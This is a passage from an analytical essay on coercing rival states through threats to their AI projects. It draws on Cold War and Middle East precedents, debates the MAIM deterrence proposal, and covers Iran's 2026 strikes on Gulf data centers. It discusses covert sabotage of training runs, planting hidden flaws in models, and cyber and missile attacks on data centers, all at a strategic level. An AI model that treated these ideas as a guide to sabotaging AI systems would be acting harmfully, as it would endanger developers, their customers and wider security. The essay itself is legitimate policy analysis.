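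Shared risk may have done more to restrain Moscow. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and most Soviet military specialists had little fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation. They worried about an endless ground war against a country of 700 million people. Zhou encouraged that worry by telling Kosygin at the airport that China would treat the destruction of its nuclear bases as war and fight to the bitter end. American intelligence considered a conventional air strike on the nuclear sites Moscow's most attractive military option but still too risky, because China might fight on for years and some of its nuclear weapons might survive.

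How close the Soviet Union came to attacking is uncertain. According to a Hoover Institution essay, Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike, and the intelligence reports that FAS cites also suggest this. Gerson finds no evidence of serious planning for a nuclear strike, but some evidence that Moscow gave more thought to a conventional one. Gerson's more cautious reading seems better, because intelligence reports from 1969 may partly reflect threats that Soviet officials were deliberately spreading.

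### A small concession

The Soviet threats persuaded China to talk and to drop a precondition, but not to give up any territory. In their book chapter *Standoffs*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann therefore call this a "feeble" success at best. The Belfer Center's *Leveraging the Specter of Nuclear War* notes that optimists and pessimists about nuclear coercion both cite the 1969 case, and that the major datasets code it differently.

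Another critic, Hyun-Binn Cho, thinks China returned to talks with Moscow partly to bring Washington closer. Romanian diplomats had passed on word that Nixon wanted better relations with China, and some Chinese officials believed that talking to Moscow would help. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, reply that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that Nixon's message doesn't appear in the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians. Cho does accept that the August threat had an immediate effect on Beijing.

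The timing supports Downes and Glaser. According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, Beijing was already showing signs of warming to Washington in the autumn of 1968. That interest can't by itself explain why China brushed off Soviet invitations in the spring of 1969 but accepted one in the autumn. The opening to America may have made the concession easier to accept, but the war preparations that began on the day of Helms's disclosure suggest that fear was the main reason for it.

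For AI, the size of the demand matters more than this dispute. Moscow asked China only to talk. In the earlier formula for critical risk, suppose Beijing valued refusing to talk at 1, talking at -1, and war at -90. The critical risk is then 2/91, or about 2%, so even a chance of war slightly above that would have been a good reason to comply. A government that believed its future depended on AI would lose far more by halting its project than China did by talking, and in the earlier example its critical risk was 50%.

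China also kept its nuclear program. It tested two nuclear devices in the last week of September, while its leaders were expecting an attack, and the Indian foreign ministry reported that China was moving some nuclear facilities to Tibet. Moscow had threatened the program to get something else, so the 1969 crisis doesn't directly test whether such threats can stop a nuclear program. But it provides no example of a nuclear-armed state abandoning a strategic technology because a rival threatened to bomb it.

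Such successes are uncommon. Downes and Glaser count ten threats since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened nuclear use if the target refused. They judge that about 30% worked, including those in 1969 and the Cuban missile crisis. An attacker using drones or malware against a data center would make a weaker threat than most of these, unless the target thought nuclear weapons might follow.

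### Two reactors and a computer worm

Israel has twice destroyed another country's reactor from the air. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel wanted to deny Iraq plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Iraq, nine months into a war with Iran, did not retaliate, and the raid did not lead to wider fighting.

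The reactor never operated, but Iraq continued its program in secret. Saddam Hussein's government put far more money and people into enriching uranium, a different route to a bomb, and inspectors discovered the scale of the work only after the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. It's hard to know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, so the raid may have both delayed an Iraqi bomb and strengthened Iraq's determination to build one.

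The other raid was more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and no one has shown that it rebuilt the reactor. The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, could say that nothing important had happened because he had kept the reactor secret and Israel stayed officially silent for more than ten years. The owner of a large commercial data center could not pretend that it had never existed, because its customers and neighbors would know about it.

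Stuxnet was more like the quiet sabotage that some expect against AI projects. Most experts attribute this computer worm to the United States and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges around the start of 2010, and outside analysts have generally blamed the worm. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of other computers, and security researchers found it in 2010. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later installed many more. It did not respond with military force, though American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks and for wiping thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. It is uncertain whether these attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

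Stuxnet slowed Iran's program, but it could hardly have coerced Iran while it remained hidden. If engineers think a centrifuge is faulty, they order a new part, and their government doesn't fear escalation because it doesn't know it is under attack. The same would be true of sabotage that made AI training runs keep failing for no apparent reason.

### Iran from June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. It bombed nuclear sites, air defenses and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, when its bombers dropped heavy penetrating bombs on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow and on Natanz. Both governments said they meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

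Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people. Iranian authorities reported more than a thousand deaths in Iran. Iran responded more cautiously to the American attack, firing a small salvo at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. It was apparently trying to retaliate without starting a longer war. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

The pause lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Their aims now went beyond the nuclear program, and they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states that host American forces, and its targets included commercial data centers. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, fell sharply. This war spread much further than the one in June 2025, although no one used a nuclear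 weapon.

The condition of the Iranian program is now hard to judge. The campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency told its member states that it still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

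Before the attacks, inspectors had been measuring Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment Iran could use to enrich it further, and also ended the inspections outsiders relied on to know where the material was. Shapiro (2026) reports in *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities* that the IAEA regards this lack of information as a serious concern in its own right. Iran's program has lost years of industrial work, but nobody outside the country can say with confidence whether it has stopped.

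Attackers of AI projects could face the same tradeoff. If strikes drove a rival to hide its chips and expel foreign visitors, the attacker would know less about the surviving work and might prolong the campaign by striking again with worse information.

### Why most of these attacks stayed limited

The attackers in these cases mainly sought denial by putting a reactor, some centrifuges or an enrichment plant out of action. None of the targets agreed to end its program because a shared risk of nuclear disaster had become unbearable. The attacks therefore provide little support for Schelling's mechanism, and they are only weak evidence against it because the attackers hardly used it.

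The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran also couldn't have coerced through the risk of nuclear escalation, because none of the three had nuclear weapons to use against Israel or the United States. The attackers could worry about missiles, terrorism or oil prices, but they could hope to survive those. If the United States attacked China's data centers, or China attacked America's, the attacker would be striking a state able to destroy it.

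Limits on the scale of force also helped. *Threading the Needle* describes four kinds of limit an attacker can set to reduce the risk of escalation: geography, types of target, size of the force and length of the operation. Each Israeli raid on a reactor used a few aircraft against one site and was over within hours. The June 2025 campaign exceeded most of these limits but ended in twelve days. The 2026 war had much wider aims and spread across the region. A series of strikes on dozens of data centers would resemble the Iranian wars more than the Osirak raid.

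According to the same article, limited conventional force works best against a nuclear-armed rival when the attacker can survive a nuclear strike and retaliate, since the rival then has good reason not to escalate. The United States clearly meets this condition and China increasingly does. Two such states might therefore keep an exchange of strikes limited even without the one-sided advantage that Israel had over Iraq. But they would be safe because each was confident that the other would stop, and that confidence would make the danger of escalation less useful for coercion.

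Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with pre-emption against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison helps show that states will use force to stop a technology they fear, but it is much less useful for estimating how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

### The strikes that governments decided against

A list of actual attacks is also a misleading sample, because governments tend to attack when they think the danger is manageable. In the early 1960s American officials considered ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including military action, and sounded out the Soviets, who weren't interested. By September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers preferred to let China test a weapon rather than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites, and China tested one the following month. The Soviet diplomat's question over lunch in 1969 therefore raised an idea that Washington had once put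 to Moscow.

In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared options for bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. The Pentagon was confident that it could destroy the reactor, but thought North Korea might respond by invading the South or shelling Seoul, which lies within range of artillery near the border. It estimated that a full war would cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties in the first three months. The administration negotiated instead. North Korea agreed that October to freeze its plutonium program, but eventually left the agreement and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

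North Korea had no tested nuclear weapon in 1994, but its conventional forces were enough to make the strike look too dangerous. This qualifies the contrast between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear targets. States are likely to attack a government when its retaliation seems tolerable, which depends on its artillery, allies and geography as well as its warheads.

Some invented numbers show how much this selection could distort the record. Suppose governments consider twenty attacks, ten with a 2% risk each of a catastrophic war and ten with a 30% risk each. If they carry out only the safer ten, there is about an 82% chance that no catastrophe follows, and a historian might conclude that preventive attacks are fairly safe. If they had carried out all twenty, at least one catastrophe would have been almost certain. The historian's conclusion would be reasonable for attacks like Osirak but badly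 wrong for attacks like the one the Soviet Union considered in 1969.

The bias might be smaller than this, because officials can also overestimate danger. Perhaps China would have responded to a raid on its nuclear sites in 1964 with only angry speeches, but we can't observe the outcomes of attacks that never happened. Still, in nearly all the cases most like an attack on American or Chinese data centers, where the target could do terrible harm in reply, the would-be attacker held back. Past strikes are therefore a poor guide to how such an attack would end.

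Selection also affects the target. Downes and Glaser point out that states can usually leave a crisis before the most serious threats arrive, so those that remain tend to be determined. Mao paid little attention to Soviet nuclear superiority when he ordered the first ambush, and only new evidence that Moscow was serious changed his mind five months later. A government that keeps building its AI system after a rival has openly threatened sabotage has probably already taken that threat into account. To change its mind, the rival would have to reveal something new about how much it cares or how much risk it will accept.

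## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone advises it, and want to turn those threats into a stable system. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff between two states with second-strike forces. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already written in *TIME* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

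### What would set off an attack

The only state with superintelligence might invent weapons that could neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would see a threat to their survival either way, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure them.

The proposal also assumes that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the chip supply chain is fragile. If all this is true, a government that feared a rival's project could disrupt it, the rival would know this, and neither would make an open bid for dominance.

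The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Human researchers using AI tools wouldn't count, and neither would a data center that only runs a chatbot for customers.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. The first two columns of the table follow Hendrycks and colleagues, and the third shows which of the four ways to coerce each step uses.

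| Step | What the attacker does | How it would mainly coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the project is doing and where it is weak | It wouldn't, by itself |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil the training of a model | Denial |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the cooling or power of a data center | Denial, with a hint of worse to come |
| Kinetic strike | Destroys chips and buildings | Denial, a deliberate threat of wider war, and perhaps shared risk |
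| Broader hostilities | Threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI | Punishment, a deliberate threat of wider war, and perhaps shared risk |

### Two readings of the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM and MAD have different structures. MAD depends on retaliation, while under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project first, because the project looks dangerous, and nobody has to know who did it. If training runs keep failing, the project falls behind no matter who is responsible. On this reading, MAIM is deterrence by denial, and could work even on a government that had no fear of war.

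But Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on fear. They want worried states to keep increasing the pressure and show that they are willing to go further. They think some vagueness about the exact threshold is useful, and expect a rival to learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. If the rival hardened its data centers anyway and refused to negotiate, they think other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps." They don't specify these steps, but the upper rungs of their escalation ladder are missile strikes and attacks on things other than AI.

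The two readings call for different behavior. Denial often works best in secret, since a victim that finds the malware will remove it. But a government can't give in to pressure without knowing who is making the demand. An attacker could begin secretly and reveal itself later, but it would then lose the deniability that made the early attacks safe.

The pressure isn't necessarily the kind Schelling described, which comes from the risk of a war neither side chooses. A state that climbs the escalation ladder one deliberate step at a time is threatening to choose a larger war. MAIM therefore seems to be denial backed by a deliberate threat, and Schelling's mechanism would matter mainly near the top of the ladder, where both governments could lose control of events.

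### When stopping costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, doubted that denial could deter a determined rival. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival sabotage it, because it loses the program either way, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

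The earlier invented numbers illustrate this. A government gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 40 if it falls behind. If sabotage leaves it only a 10% chance of success, carrying on is worth 1 minus 36, or -35, while stopping means falling behind, which is worth -40. The government therefore carries on, unless finishing the project would lower its payoff by more than 5.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the threats applied mainly to intelligence recursion, the state might also choose slower and less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow AI down, but in making it they concede that the threat might not make the rival give up.

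A better answer is that both countries could stop. Rehman and colleagues treat halting as the loss of the program, but that loss is much worse if the rival's program continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence slows both sides, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own. Suppose a joint halt is worth -5 to the government, while failing alone is still worth -40. If sabotage cuts the chance of success to one half, carrying on is worth 5 minus 20, or -15, so the government would rather join the halt even if there were no risk of war.

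The RAND objection is therefore strong against a one-sided demand but much weaker against an offer for both sides to stop. That offer would have to be believable, each side would need a way to check on the other, and the country making it would need something to give up. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. For the same reason, Russia has less to offer in return.

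### Delay or defeat

The proposal assumes that sabotage works well. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis thinks it would usually only cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier copy. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through many kinds of machines run by different companies, and the operators could cut the power before it reached most of them. By his figure, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. He has also seen crisis games in which the United States and China continually sabotage each other and both keep advancing, but more slowly. He calls this a limited sample.

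Sabotage might also get harder with repetition. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether each side would eventually run out of methods as the other fixed the weaknesses earlier attacks had exposed.

A delay may still be enough, because a lead is measured in time. In an April 2025 essay on MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If so, a six-month delay to American projects would let China catch up. A commenter defending MAIM under their essay argued that even stealing a finished model counts as this kind of attack, since it narrows the gap. But the commenter added that a gap of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability once AI was speeding up its own development.

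Doubt can cause delay too. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely say that it had. The Pentagon might then hesitate to trust the model with military work, and the Chinese wouldn't need to destroy a single chip. (For physical strikes, the delay depends on how much computing power the attacker destroys and how fast the owner can replace it.)

Abecassis expects sabotage to deter too little if it can only delay a project that could bring world dominance. The attacker would need to threaten broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. He treats this as a defect of MAIM, and it is one for anyone who wants stability, but it would also bring the proposal closer to Schelling's kind of coercion.

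### Safe sabotage frightens less

To limit the danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend remote data centers. They also want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, talk regularly about their limits, use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and avoid hardening projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher suggest avoiding large jumps in severity, setting up emergency communication channels, and showing that any strikes would hit only data centers and not cities. They also ask what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

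Delaney similarly writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the companies were doing and disrupt it with cyberattacks, so they would have less reason to use missiles.

These measures make sabotage safer to carry out but remove some of the danger that Schelling's mechanism needs. If data centers are in remote places, a strike leaves few deaths to avenge. A victim that knows the escalation ladder knows what is likely to come next and how to end the exchange. A working telephone line lets both governments correct mistakes. In the best case, the victim has no particular reason to fear a nuclear war, so only denial, punishment or a deliberate threat could make it stop.

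If sabotage under MAIM is reliably safe, it has to work by destroying the project's prospects. Sabotage can frighten the rival with a war that nobody controls only if some of the safety measures are missing or likely to fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't use Schelling's terms, but their essay suggests a good reply. MAIM might be predictable near the bottom of the escalation ladder and uncertain near the top. Cyberattacks would follow known rules and make the project unlikely to succeed, but nobody could promise that a government that kept going would never provoke something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend clear red lines, strategic ambiguity and constant communication, which would be contradictory if all three applied to the same step but make more sense if the clarity applies to early sabotage and the ambiguity to what follows it.

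The arithmetic supports this reply. Let $p$ be the chance that the project succeeds despite the sabotage, if no war comes. Suppose that failing costs the government the same $Y$ as giving way. With $W$ and $D$ as before, its critical risk is

$$\frac{p(W+Y)}{p(W+Y)+D-Y}.$$

With the earlier values of 10, 40 and 90, the government would still accept up to a 50% risk of war when sabotage has no effect ($p=1$). That limit falls to 33% when $p$ is one half and 9% when $p$ is one tenth. If finishing the project would also lower the government's payoff by 3, the 9% limit drops to about 4%. A government that would otherwise have accepted a 50% risk of war could therefore give in to a small remaining risk once sabotage had nearly ruined its chances of success.

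But if sabotage lowers the chance of success only to 80%, the critical risk is still 44%, so any small risk left after the safety measures would make little difference. The reply works if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how vulnerable AI projects are, and mostly fails if Abecassis is right.

The answer could also change over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that state-backed AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they call dangerously unstable. The uncontrolled risk would be high, and states would have few ways to apply limited pressure first.

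Some of the RAND critics want to make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, while both countries promise not to attack each other's AI. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If such plans worked, an attacker would expect little from any strike that wasn't very large. They hope it would then not attack, but an attacker that still feared for its survival would have no milder option likely to work.

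### Would the attacker dare?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning for the opposite purpose. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response, and conclude that vague threats can deter. If so, a vague threat could also protect an American data center. Ambiguity about escalation helps whichever government is more willing to tolerate it, which under MAIM is not necessarily the attacker.

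Some have proposed making the defender's threat official. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses MAIM alongside a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Their suggestion is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay called threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening," and conceded that a state might well choose them, although the result would be destabilizing. The two governments would then be in the contest Powell described, which is won by the side willing to bear more risk.

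Current international norms favor AI developers over those who would attack them. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war.

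Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might still risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. If so, the attacker may become willing to take that risk just as it loses its leverage, because a danger that builds slowly coerces least when a project is nearly finished.

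### Knowing when the line has been crossed

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation likely enough to deter, and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear, and the reply is very likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Their objection shows that some features, such as identifying the attacker, don't matter for MAIM. It is much weaker against the need to recognize the trigger and to have weapons that work, because a state that plans to act first needs both.

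The trigger is hard to recognize because AI research may be automated gradually. AIs might write some of the code one year and design some of the experiments later, without any single step seeming to justify a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already be visible in the work of coding agents at AI companies. Abecassis calls this problem "salami slicing," after the tactic of taking something disputed a little at a time. Delaney answers that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

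Abecassis finds another difficulty in how MAIM would obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. But a threat to punish violations gives a state little leverage if it can't detect them, and it may need inspections to do so. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets other than dangerous AI projects, but it would then be starting at a higher level of escalation. Espionage could also solve the problem if it provides enough information before inspections begin, and Hendrycks and Khoja think lax security at AI companies currently makes this fairly easy.

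Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that spying would be good enough. China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American analysts might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance, as many in Washington did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Spying would be harder still if development were spread over many laboratories, and a state caught watching a rival's laboratory would find it hard to prove that it wasn't stealing the technology.

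These errors could reinforce each other. If Washington believed that Beijing was about to attack an American project, it might strike Chinese projects first, and Beijing would have the same reason to strike first. Of the dangers in this debate, this is the closest to those Schelling described, because two frightened governments could go to war because of bad information. The risk is poorly suited to coercion, though, because a government that halted its project would struggle to prove that it had done so.

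Hendrycks and Khoja say that the problems Arnold raises would arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and verification would reduce them. Both claims are plausible, but if the race itself produces the danger, one government can't escape it just by complying with its rival's demand. The rival has to slow down too, and each government needs evidence that the other has done so.

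For this reason Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than they can tell whether AIs are doing research on their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later and similar proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. An early line would also give a small monthly risk of war more time to add up. But countries would have to give up some useful AI well before they could be sure it was dangerous.

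### Delaney's odds

Delaney has put numbers on the argument, using the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | about 60% |
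| All three | about 25% |

Delaney's second estimate already requires a delay of at least six months, so multiplying the first two gives a 42% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by that much. The 25% is the chance that this happens and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance of a six-month slowdown, which doesn't quite fit his definitions. The 42% is closer to an estimate for denial, and the 25% to one for coercion.

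Even Delaney's third estimate rests only partly on fear of war. He bases it on China's ability to disrupt American AI fairly well without nuclear weapons and on Americans' strong preference for avoiding a major war. He also leaves out of the product the case in which the threat alone works and China never has to attack, which would be the greatest success for a theory of deterrence. The true chance that MAIM restrains the United States could therefore be higher than 25%.

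Modest disagreements about the three estimates would also change the total considerably. It would be about 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

Delaney says that the second and third estimates affect each other. China will fear escalation too, particularly if it would have to strike American soil, and it is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. A greater risk of escalation may make the United States more willing to concede after an attack, but also make China less willing to attack.

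Some invented numbers, combined with Delaney's 70% for the first claim, show the effect. If sabotage were very safe, China might carry it out effectively 80% of the time, but the United States might back down only 30% of the time, for a combined probability of about 17%. If sabotage were extremely dangerous, the United States might back down 80% of the time, but China might dare to act only 20% of the time, or about 11% overall. Delaney's own estimates lie between these extremes and give a higher combined probability than either. On these assumptions, MAIM would coerce best at some middle level of danger. Neither government would know that level in advance, and each would have reasons to misrepresent it.

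## Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which also suffered damage at a site in Bahrain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the attacks don't test MAIM directly. But they show what governments and companies did after a hostile state destroyed data centers and threatened to destroy more.

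### What Iran attacked and the reasons it gave

The attacks came a day after the American and Israeli war against Iran began. AWS said that drones "directly struck" its two Emirati sites and that another drone landed near its site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran may not have been aiming at the Bahrain site.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the data centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) largely accepts this. It points out that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, and that Claude runs on AWS. But the military's use of AWS doesn't show that it used these data centers. AWS has data centers in many countries, and American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American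 bases unless they have special authorization. Researchers at Just Security, cited by Georgia Tech, knew of no such authorization for the Gulf.

Iran may also have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington, or to frighten investors. Emirati and Saudi AI companies had agreed to drop Chinese technology in exchange for American chips, so their data centers were a visible sign that they had sided with the United States. The data centers may also have been easy to hit, since they are large and fragile and had no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some of those that got through hit airports and hotels. By early April only about four had hit data centers.

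The Guards later gave other reasons for their attacks. On 2 April they said they had destroyed an Amazon center in Bahrain in retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. On 21 July the Guards fired cruise missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that they called this a reply to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. They also said Amazon served American military intelligence, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). CNN counted at least five data centers in the region that Iran and the United States had attacked by early August.

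### A large local loss and a small one for Amazon

The March attacks damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged them further. Banking apps stopped working. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones," groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain operation was effectively offline and that data there could not be restored either.

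Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter. The company says it will replace what it lost in the Gulf.

A few drones disabled a cloud region for more than six months but did little harm to the company that owned it. A government whose main AI project depended on those buildings would have suffered far more. The July attack had even less effect than the March attacks, because Amazon had already moved its customers. Tom's Hardware found no effect on the company's services, and the AWS status page didn't confirm the strike, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

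### How the United States and the Gulf states replied

The strike most likely to have been retaliation in kind came on 11 March, when a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. CNN describes an American attack on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's attacks on its neighbors' data centers. The evidence for that motive is thin. Georgia Tech's account says only that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. According to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026), the bank reportedly pays the salaries of Iranian soldiers and Revolutionary Guards, which would have made it a tempting target even if Iran had not attacked data centers.

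Around the same time, an Iranian news agency called big technology companies' sites in the region "enemy technology infrastructure." The Guards published a list of 29 targets, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Within two weeks of the first strike, the two sides were therefore attacking or threatening a wider range of civilian targets, though with the same conventional weapons.

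The American bombing in July began before that month's attack on Amazon, so it wasn't a reply to it. American forces had struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites on 26 June (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). On 23 July they completed their 13th consecutive night of strikes (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*), so the nightly raids must have begun around 11 July, ten days before Iran hit Amazon again. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that some of these strikes targeted the forces behind an attack on American troops in Jordan on 17 July. There is no sign that it cited Amazon's losses as a reason for any of them.

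The Gulf states mainly defended themselves. The UAE had shot down more than 2,800 missiles and drones by 10 May, and Gulf governments condemned the attacks as violations of their sovereignty. Saudi aircraft secretly bombed launch sites in Iran after a broad bombardment of Saudi Arabia that damaged one of its main oil refineries. None of these actions seems to have been a response to the loss of data centers in particular.

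The United States was already at war with Iran when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers, so a few extra raids in retaliation would have been hard to distinguish from the rest of the campaign. The lack of a visible response therefore doesn't show that Washington is indifferent to attacks on American companies' data centers. In peacetime, the same attack might have drawn a visible response.

### Threats against Stargate and the seabed

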